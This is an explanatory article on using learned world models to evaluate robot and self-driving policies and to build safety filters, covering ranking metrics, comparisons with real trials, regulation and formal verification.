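The model ranks all five policies correctly, and the Pearson correlation between the two rows of success rates is 0.99. But the model overstates success by 19 points on average, which would fail the 15-point threshold. Correlation measures only how closely the results fit a straight line, so it stays the same if a model adds 20 points to every score or halves all the differences between policies. Here the gap between policies A and E is 60 points in reality and 30 in the model.

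Many studies also report the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. A policy's violation is the largest real difference in success between it and any policy that the model ranks on the wrong side of it, and the MMRV is the average violation over all policies. For the table above, the MMRV is 0. If the model had swapped C and D, each would have a violation of 0.15, and the MMRV would be (0.15 + 0.15) / 5 = 0.06. Yu and colleagues use the same name for a version that counts places in the ranking, which gives 0.2 for the same swap, so results from different papers may not be comparable.

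A correct ranking is enough to choose the best policy, but not to decide whether a policy is good enough to use. If the robot has to succeed at least 70% of the time, C, D and E would pass in the model, but only E actually succeeds that often.

The engineer could correct the scores by fitting a line to the five results. Real success rises by about two percentage points for each point in the model, so a new policy that scores 80% in the model would probably succeed about 72% of the time on the robot. This correction works only if the model's error on the new policy follows the same pattern as its errors on the other five. A policy trained in the model might score 95% by exploiting the model's errors, and the line would predict a real success rate of 101%. Of roughly 40 works that Yu and colleagues surveyed, about a dozen checked whether a model ranked fixed policies correctly, but essentially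 none measured the gap between predicted and real success for policies optimized in the model.

The real success rates are uncertain as well. If a policy succeeds in 8 of 10 real attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 94%. With 80 successes in 100 attempts, it would still run from 71% to 87%. Simulated attempts are easier to run, but adding more of them only narrows the interval around the model's predicted success rate, which may be wrong. A thousand rollouts of policy A would give an interval of about 52% to 58%, but the true rate is 20%.

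Engineers can combine real and simulated trials using a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a policy succeeds in 85% of 1,000 simulated rollouts, and an engineer repeats 50 of the starting scenes on the robot. In five of these the model predicted success and the robot failed, and in two the model predicted failure and the robot succeeded. The model therefore overstates the success rate by about 3/50, or 6 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 79%.

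The 95% margin of error is about 10.5 points, barely smaller than the 11 points from the 50 real attempts alone. If the model had been wrong in only three scenes, each time predicting a success, the correction would be the same, but the margin would fall to about 7 points. The model saves real trials only if it predicts individual attempts correctly, and a high correlation between average success rates doesn't show that it does.

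### What the comparisons with real robots found

The most thorough comparison used more than 1,600 real trials. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to robots in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). Their model takes the planned poses of a two-armed ALOHA 2 robot and predicts the images from the robot's four cameras together.

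Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) used much smaller models in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*. Each model learns a single task from about 600 recordings of play, which one person can collect in six hours. It generates 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card and stays stable for more than ten minutes.

The video company Runway tested its own product, GWM-Robotics, in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026) and collected more than 16,000 human ratings of 1,450 rollouts.

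| Study | Policies and tasks | Who judged the rollouts | Correlation with real results | Success in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Eight versions of one policy, five tasks | People | Strong in familiar scenes, 0.86 across altered scenes for one policy | Too low |
| Wang and colleagues | Four types of policy at several stages of training, four tasks | Scoring rules for each task | 0.85 to 0.99, depending on the task | Slightly too high on three tasks |
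| Chen and colleagues | Eight policies, one type of arm | About ten people per rollout | 0.95 | Not assessed |
| Ma and colleagues | Several versions of one policy, three tasks | Three people per rollout | 0.94 | 12 points too low on average for one version |

All four models ranked policies well, but the correlations are less impressive than they look. Wang and colleagues included policies from early in training, which are easy to tell apart from finished ones. They also took all 20 starting positions for each task from the model's training distribution, where it should be most accurate. Ma and colleagues combined results from three tasks of very different difficulty. A model that captured only that blocks are harder to stack than bowls could achieve a fairly high correlation without distinguishing between versions of the policy.

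The many ratings in Runway's study make each policy's score more precise, but the correlation rests on only eight policies, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.99. The raters correctly identified the best and worst policies but misordered some of the six in between. Their scores measured progress towards the goal rather than success. Runway also compared its model with PolaRiS, which reconstructs real scenes in 3D, and reported correlations of 0.986 and 0.98 on a smaller set of policies, a difference too small to show which is better. The result is promising for choosing between policies, but Runway sells the model and acknowledges that the study did not test absolute success rates.

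Quevedo and colleagues found that their early model underestimated success for actions like those in its training data and overestimated it for unfamiliar ones, although it still ranked the policies correctly. This pattern is more dangerous than the reverse, because a new policy that behaves strangely gets a better score than it deserves. In the later version, *WorldGym*, success rates again correlated highly with real ones. An online summary by Paper Notes gives the correlation as 0.78.

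Wang and colleagues also had people steer the simulated robot to collect demonstrations. One type of policy achieved an average task score of 87.9% when trained only on these demonstrations and 90.3% when trained on the same number of real ones. The gap was larger for the vision-language-action model π0.5, which scored 73.1% with the simulated demonstrations and 88.8% with the real ones. A world model good enough to rank policies can apparently still miss something that a policy needs to learn.

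#### Scenes the robot has not seen

Choromanski and colleagues also tested scenes unlike those in the training data. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to a photograph of a real scene. A second version of Veo then generated the matching views from the other three cameras. To check the predictions, the researchers built the same scenes on a real table.

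For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that soft toys would hurt performance least, a changed background would hurt it more, and having to handle an unfamiliar object would hurt it most. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure of ranking error, was 0.06. The predicted videos also showed why the policy failed. In one, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did so badly that it was hard to rank them.

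This is good evidence that a general video model can help in new scenes, at least when the changes are mostly visual. The rollouts lasted only eight seconds, though, and the paper acknowledges that contact with small objects remains difficult. In one example, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else.

It is less clear what makes one model a better evaluator than another. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) studied this using more than 324,000 rollouts across seven world models and eight tasks. It found that reliability depended on the training data, the way the model receives actions, its memory and the choice of metric. The paper's own model was trained on over 12,000 hours of data and did 14.9% better than strong baselines on the main measure of agreement.

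### Looking for dangerous behaviour

Some tests are too dangerous to run on a real robot with real people, so Choromanski and colleagues used their model to search for unsafe behaviour, a practice known as red teaming. They generated instructions and matching pictures of tables with hazards, such as a knife or a person's hand. They then used a language model to keep only the scenes where recognising the danger required both the picture and the instruction, and where the instruction left room for a mistake.

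In one simulated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was lying on it. The researchers then recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

The model can therefore find real dangers before anyone gets hurt. But the study reports examples rather than rates, so it doesn't show how many predicted dangers were false alarms or how many real dangers the model missed. Engineers can rule out a false alarm by spending some time testing it with a dummy hand. Missed dangers are worse because engineers don't know to test for them.

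A calculation shows how much missed failures matter. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a policy knocks the mug off the bench less than once in 1,000 attempts. If there are no falls in n attempts, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n, so the robot would need 3,000 attempts without a fall. A model can run 3,000 rollouts much more easily. But if it reproduces only a fraction s of the real falls, the limit becomes:

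3 / (n × s)

To estimate s, the engineer could run the same policies in the model from the starting scenes of 20 real falls. If the model also predicts a fall in 12 of them, s is about 0.6, and 3,000 clean rollouts show only that the rate is below 1 in 600. With just 20 cases, s could be as low as 0.39, which raises the limit to about 1 in 390. If s is zero, as it is for spills in the model fitted to the operator's recordings, clean rollouts put no limit on the rate, however many there are.

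Even this assumes that the model can predict falls nobody has seen yet as well as it predicts the 20 recorded ones. That seems optimistic for rare accidents, because a model usually learns least about the events that are rarest in its training data.

### Tornadoes and elephants

The problem is most obvious for self-driving cars, where the most serious events are also among the rarest. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. That month, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a driving simulator based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The model generates both camera images and data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

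Engineers can change how the car drives in the simulation, for example to find out whether it could safely have kept going where it gave way. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or use words to request changes such as snow or a different time of day. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

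Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant. The company says it can explore situations its fleet has never observed because Genie 3 was trained on a large and varied set of videos. Waymo gives no figures for how closely simulated drives match real ones.

General video can teach a model what an elephant looks like, but it is weaker evidence of how an elephant reacts to a braking car or of what lidar would record. If Waymo's cars have never encountered an elephant, Waymo can't check the prediction against its own recordings. The model is therefore likely to be least accurate, and hardest to check, for the events that engineers most want to simulate.

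If engineers only want to know whether the car notices a large, unexpected obstacle and stops, the elephant's exact movements hardly matter. A truck facing the wrong way is a new arrangement of familiar things, so the model's prediction is probably more reliable than for a tornado, which changes how the car itself moves. Engineers can check some of this indirectly by leaving recorded rare events out of the training data and having the model predict them, or by staging similar events with dummies on a test track.

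Simulating an event also doesn't show how often it happens. That frequency has to come from road data. Suppose a hazard occurs once in 10 million miles and the car crashes in 5% of those cases, or once in 200 million miles. If the model predicts a crash in only 1% of cases, the estimate becomes one crash in a billion miles. An error in either the hazard's frequency or the crash rate changes the estimate by the same factor.

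### What the rules require of a simulation

Regulators of road vehicles already have rules for simulation evidence. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), lets manufacturers use simulation, especially for situations that are difficult to create on a test track or road. The manufacturer must show what the simulation tool covers, that it is valid for the scenario being tested, and that its results correlate with physical tests.

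The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, lists five properties that make a simulation credible: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. In January 2026, a UNECE working party approved a draft of a broader global regulation on automated driving, which also accepts virtual tests if the manufacturer can show that the tools are credible.

A learned simulator could meet these requirements for ordinary traffic, where many real drives are available for comparison. For an event that nobody has recorded or staged, the manufacturer has no physical test to compare with the simulation and would have to argue from similar events. An assessor should also ask for the success rates themselves, not only their correlation. Retraining the model changes the simulator, so the developer has to repeat the comparison with real tests each time.

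Most robots sold in the EU will come under the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which is due to apply from January 20, 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks and keep technical documentation, including test results, but it sets no accuracy standard for simulators. An independent body must assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions if they have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

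Manufacturers have a good reason to keep safety functions separate from the learned policy. If a conventional control system limits the arm's speed and force, the manufacturer can test those limits directly on the real arm. The world model's results then mainly show how well the robot pushes mugs, and the safety of people nearby doesn't depend on the model having predicted every accident.

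## Keeping the robot safe when the model is wrong

Limits on a robot arm's speed and force protect people, but they don't stop the arm from spilling coffee. To prevent spills and falls, engineers can add a safety filter, a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any action predicted to lead to failure. The filter doesn't change the policy that chooses the actions, so the same filter can be used with a trained network, a planner or a person steering the arm by remote control.

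The filter has to intervene before the failure is visible. Once a mug has tilted past its balance point, the fingertip can't stop it from tipping over, even though nothing has spilled yet. Control engineers use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis to find such states, where failure is unavoidable, but the method normally requires equations of motion and a short list of variables. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaced the equations with a world model and the variables with the model's latent states.

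### Building the filter

1. People label the recorded camera images that show a failure, such as coffee on the bench.
2. The program trains a margin function ℓ on these labels. This small network turns a latent state into a number, which is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is a failure.
3. A learning algorithm practises inside the world model. It estimates a safety value V for each latent state, which is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it does its best to avoid failure from then on.
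4. The algorithm also learns a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest safety value.
5. On the robot, the world model predicts the latent state that the proposed action would produce. If the safety value of that state is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it follows the fallback policy.

The safety value satisfies this equation, where z′ is the predicted state after action a:

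V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) )

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a good finish can make up for a spill along the way. Taking the minimum over the whole sequence prevents this, because one failure makes the sequence's value negative.

Suppose the mug has three possible states and the robot can push hard or stop:

| State | Margin | After a hard push | After stopping | Safety value |
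|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.8 | Tilting | Upright | 0.8 |
| Tilting past its balance point | 0.3 | Spilled | Spilled | −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | Spilled | Spilled | −1 |

The tilting mug has a positive margin because no coffee has spilled yet. But both actions lead to a spill, so its safety value is min(0.3, −1) = −1. The robot can stop from the upright state, so the value there is min(0.8, 0.8) = 0.8. If the policy proposes a hard push, the world model predicts a tilting mug, and the filter stops the arm. A filter that checked only whether the predicted margin was positive would allow the push.

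Strictly speaking, the equation doesn't determine the value of the upright mug. Stopping leads back to the same state, so any number from −1 to 0.8 satisfies it. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a discounted version, which has only one solution:

V(z) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(z) + γ × min( ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) )

With γ = 0.9, the upright mug's value is 0.8 and the tilting mug's is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.87.

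### Blocks and candy

In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The researchers compared their filter with SQRL, which estimates the risk of a failure and blocks actions above a risk threshold. Each row gives the results of 50 attempts:

| | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
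|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.10 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The reduction from 18 failures to 10 could partly be luck, but the filter also avoided SQRL's sharp change between two similar thresholds. In one recorded 28-step failure, the margin function detected the fall only at the last step, while the safety value was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip.

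In the real-world test, a robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The researchers wanted a policy that made mistakes, so they trained one on demonstrations in which people lifted a sealed bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled candy from the open bag in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in four with it. In three of those four, only one candy fell out. The filter didn't interfere with a second policy that had learned to grasp the bag properly.

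The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations of spills. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes the model can predict, so someone has to record failures first. The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it did not prevent spills from stiffer bags of M&M's. With one of these bags, it intervened before any candy fell, but too late to stop the spill. The researchers suspect that the image encoder handled the new bags but the model had not learned how they move.

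Later work makes the filter more flexible. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) adjusts the proposed action smoothly instead of switching to the fallback policy. *AnySafe* (2025) lets an engineer use an image to specify a new kind of failure while the robot is in use, without training another filter.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

A world model can also make a dangerous action look safe when the hazard is missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. When the car drove into such a hazard, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A safety filter based on that prediction would let the car drive on.

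UNISafe detects unfamiliar situations by measuring how much several small predictors disagree, as Plan2Explore does, after subtracting the randomness each predictor estimates. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, UNISafe treats the state as a failure when calculating safety values, so the fallback policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. Penalising uncertainty during policy training is a similar idea, but a filter like UNISafe also works with policies trained elsewhere.

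The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recordings kept out of training. For a robot playing Jenga, the researchers set aside 30 recordings. For each one, they found the level of disagreement that only a tenth of its steps exceeded. They used the 28th lowest of these levels as the threshold. A new recording from the same source has at least a 90% chance of having a level at or below the threshold. The method limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will detect unfamiliar ones.

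| Failures | No filter | Earlier latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling out the middle block of a stack, simulated | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| The same task with varied block size, weight and friction | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Replaying 50 real Jenga attempts that had ended in collapse | 100%, by selection | 82% | 8% |

UNISafe was more cautious, so it left more attempts unfinished. The share rose from 1% to 8% on the first task and from 0% to 14% on the second. If even the fallback action leads to strong disagreement, the robot halts so that a person can take over.

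Predictors can also agree on a wrong answer. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that suddenly went 1.5 times as fast in a slippery area. The predictors had learned from drives without the slippery area, and their disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. But the prediction error did change, which is the distance between the latent state the model had predicted and the one it calculated from the next camera image.

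Cao and Bansal use this surprise to make the filter more cautious. Instead of relying on the predicted latent state alone, their program searches all states within a certain radius of it and uses the lowest safety value it finds. The radius depends on recent prediction errors:

new α = α + 0.05 × (0.2 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and the next radius is the (1 − α) quantile of the errors so far. Starting from α = 0.20, a miss lowers α to 0.16, so the radius grows from the 80th percentile to the 84th. Each step without a miss raises α by 0.01. Four such steps cancel one miss, so in the long run about one error in five exceeds the radius. The program also sets an upper limit on the radius, because latent states too far from the prediction may not correspond to anything physically possible.

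They tested the method by replaying recordings of a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In 480 runs, they compared four filters under normal conditions, with a sudden jerk, and with delayed camera images. When the images were delayed, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. The search for the lowest value increased the computing time per step from 18 to 40 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for 15 commands a second.

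But a surprise comes only after a wrong prediction. A car on a slippery road may have several steps to react, but a hard push on a full mug may spill the coffee at once. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

### Missed hazards and needless stops

A filter can prevent every failure by refusing every action, so it should be judged by how many safe actions it refuses for a given rate of missed hazards. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated ball that had to roll through a maze without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. When the filter refused an action, the ball braked.

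They calibrated the filter on 598 hazards, meaning recorded actions that led to a collision, each from a different recording. To limit missed hazards to 2%, the program sorted the hazards' danger scores and used the 11th lowest as the threshold, so ten of the 598 would have passed. The first filter in the table used the planner's latent states, while the second had its own encoder, trained only to recognise hazards.

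| Limit on missed hazards | Safe actions refused, planner's latent states | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

The right limit depends on how much worse a failure is than a needless stop. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 pushes a day, ten of them hazardous, and uses the first filter. With a limit of 2%, it misses 0.2 hazards a day and refuses 299 safe pushes. With a limit of 10%, it misses one hazard and refuses 104 safe pushes. The stricter limit prevents 0.8 more failures a day but causes 195 more needless stops, so it is worthwhile only if a failure is worse than about 240 stops. A burned hand is probably that bad, but a few drops of coffee on the bench probably are not.

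Needless refusals can also keep the robot from finishing its task. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. With the first filter, it reached only 39% of the reachable goals, and 4% of all runs ended in a collision. With the separate encoder, it again reached 72%, and 7% of all runs ended in a collision.

The planner's latent states caused more refusals because they didn't record where the block was. Mootz and colleagues define a measure called overlap to detect this problem. They group similar latent states and actions, then calculate the share of safe actions whose group also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per group must refuse all of these safe actions to avoid accepting a recorded hazard. The overlap was about 96% for the planner's latent states and 45% for the separate encoder's. The actual filters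 could make distinctions within a group, so they refused far fewer safe actions.

The 2% limit holds for hazards like those in the calibration data, which came from random actions. A planner or a trained policy proposes different actions, and the researchers leave a guarantee for those actions to future work.

### Training under a cost limit

Developers can also make the policy safer, so that a filter has to intervene less often. In constrained training, each failure carries a penalty, and the policy must earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average penalty below a limit. A common method multiplies the penalty by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward. After each round of training, λ rises if the average penalty was above the limit and falls if it was below.

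Suppose hard pushes earn an average reward of 0.9 and spill 40% of the time, gentle pushes earn 0.7 and spill 5% of the time, and the limit on spills is 10%. With λ = 0, the policy pushes hard. If λ changes each round by the spill rate minus the limit, it reaches 0.6 after two rounds. Hard pushes then score 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.66 and gentle ones 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.67, so the policy switches to gentle pushes. These stay below the limit, so λ slowly falls until the policy pushes hard again. The limit therefore still allows failures. In the long run, the policy pushes hard in one round out of seven, and exactly 10% of pushes spill.

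SafeDreamer, which Weidong Huang and colleagues published in 2024, combines this method with a world model that predicts costs as well as rewards. It uses the predicted costs to plan actions and to train the policy. The researchers tested it in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals or push objects while avoiding hazards. They report nearly zero cost on various tasks, including some where the robot had only camera images.

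The method depends on correct cost predictions. The world model fitted to the operator's mug recordings predicts zero cost for hard pushes, so λ would never rise and the policy would keep pushing hard.

### When the filter has the same blind spot

The mug example also illustrates the main objection to safety filters. If the filter uses the same world model as the policy, it will approve the mistakes that model causes. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that shared representations and data create "common-mode failure", in which one fault disables both the system and its safeguard.

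The maze experiment shows that a low average miss rate can hide this problem. Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter that used the planner's latent states made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. It kept missed hazards within its 2% limit overall, but missed 15% of those caused by the block. The filter that used the separate encoder missed 3% of these and made the right decision for both scenes in 86% of pairs.

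A separate encoder can recover information that the world model discards, but not information that the camera never records. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this with a robot that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got too hot. With only an ordinary camera, the robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it lifted the pan in time in all 20.

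Their other experiment closely resembles the lidded mug problem. A robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a failure probability below 20% for more than half of the actions that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once.

The researchers then calibrated both filters to allow about 12% of spills. Both let the robot spill rice from 14% of full bottles, so calibration made even the camera-only filter fairly safe. But the camera-only filter did this by refusing most tilts, including harmless ones. It let the robot tilt only 18% of the empty bottles, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

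Calibration also needs examples of the hidden failure, so Kim and colleagues deliberately recorded 50 spills. The operator's mug recordings would be useless for this because they contain no spills after hard pushes.

Sometimes the extra sensor is needed only during training. The researchers trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. With this model and only the ordinary camera, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though earlier and at less consistent temperatures. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, but it couldn't tell how hot the wax was.

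### Safeguards that need no learned prediction

The best reply to the objection is to make some safeguards independent of the model. A scale under the bench would show whether a mug is full, and a simple rule could forbid hard pushes on full mugs. The rule would work even if the world model predicted spills badly.

The usual safeguards for people near a robot are limits on speed, distance and force, which the standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 cover for industrial robots. Suppose a laser scanner detects a person walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the control system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to brake from 1 m/s. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 m and the arm up to 0.25 m, so the scanner must trigger the stop while the person is at least 0.89 m away, plus an allowance for measurement error and outstretched hands.

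At 0.25 m/s with the same braking force, the required distance falls to about 0.31 m. The arm also has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy if it hits someone.

The fallback can be equally simple. In the maze, the ball braked at every refusal, and in 2,500 simulated checks it always stopped without a later collision. A learned fallback is less certain to work. In the wax experiment, the camera-only filter's fallback policy usually left the pan on the hotplate, so detecting danger would not have been enough. Simply stopping would also have been wrong there, and a walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall over. Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback for each task, such as "lift the pan", and test it on the real robot.

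These safeguards are cruder than a learned filter. A laser scanner can't detect when a bag of candy is about to spill, and a robot that always moves slowly gets less done. It seems sensible to use simple, independent limits wherever people could get hurt, and a learned filter for damage and mess that the limits can't prevent.

Independent safeguards also help against tampering. An attacker might alter training recordings, a downloaded model or sensor readings so that a dangerous action looks safe. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a corrupted model used as a safety checker produces a "predictive safety illusion". Statistical calibration offers little protection because it assumes new data resemble the old. Defenders can record where data and model files come from, check that nobody has changed them, compare sensors with one another,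 and review new recordings before retraining on them. They should also keep the emergency stop on separate hardware that the learned system cannot change.

### Proofs that hold inside a model

Some researchers want stronger evidence than tests can provide. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that AI systems come with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Their framework has three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. They use "world model" more broadly than roboticists usually do, to include equations that people wrote and can inspect.

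For the mug, the specification might be that the probability of a spill must stay below one in 1,000. A verifier using the world model fitted to the operator's recordings could prove that a policy of pushing every mug hard meets this specification. The proof would be valid for that model, but the real robot would spill 40% of the mugs.

The software developer Andrew Dickson raised this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. As a rough calculation, if there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, and the proof guarantees nothing in that case, the overall probability of failure could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1%. Improving the model would lower this figure much more than a stricter proof would.

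One approach is to avoid relying on a single model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues consider many possible theories of the world, weighted by how well they fit the data, and derive cautious limits on the probability of harm. The operator's recordings fit the theory that lids hide full mugs as well as they fit the theory that hard pushes are harmless, so a cautious system would not approve a hard push yet. But these limits depend on the true theory being among the candidates, so someone has to think of including a theory with hidden contents.

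Another answer is to account for the model's error in the proof. According to Mootz and colleagues, Paul Lutkus and colleagues proved in 2025 that a controller designed with latent states keeps the real system safe if it stays far enough from the predicted danger, at a distance proportional to the model's prediction error. For example, if predictions of the mug's position can be wrong by 1 cm, the controller has to keep the predicted position more than 1 cm from the edge of the bench.

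Mootz and colleagues showed in 2026 that this margin isn't enough if different real situations have the same latent state. The proof then needs a second margin, large enough for the most dangerous of those situations. When full and empty mugs look identical, no hard push can be proved safe, which is the right result. But calculating either margin requires the true state of the world, which the robot's recordings usually don't contain.

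For now, proofs are most convincing when the model is small enough to check. The stopping-distance calculation is a proof of this kind. Its world model consists of a walking speed, a reaction time and a braking rate, and an engineer can test the last two on the real arm with a stopwatch and a ruler.
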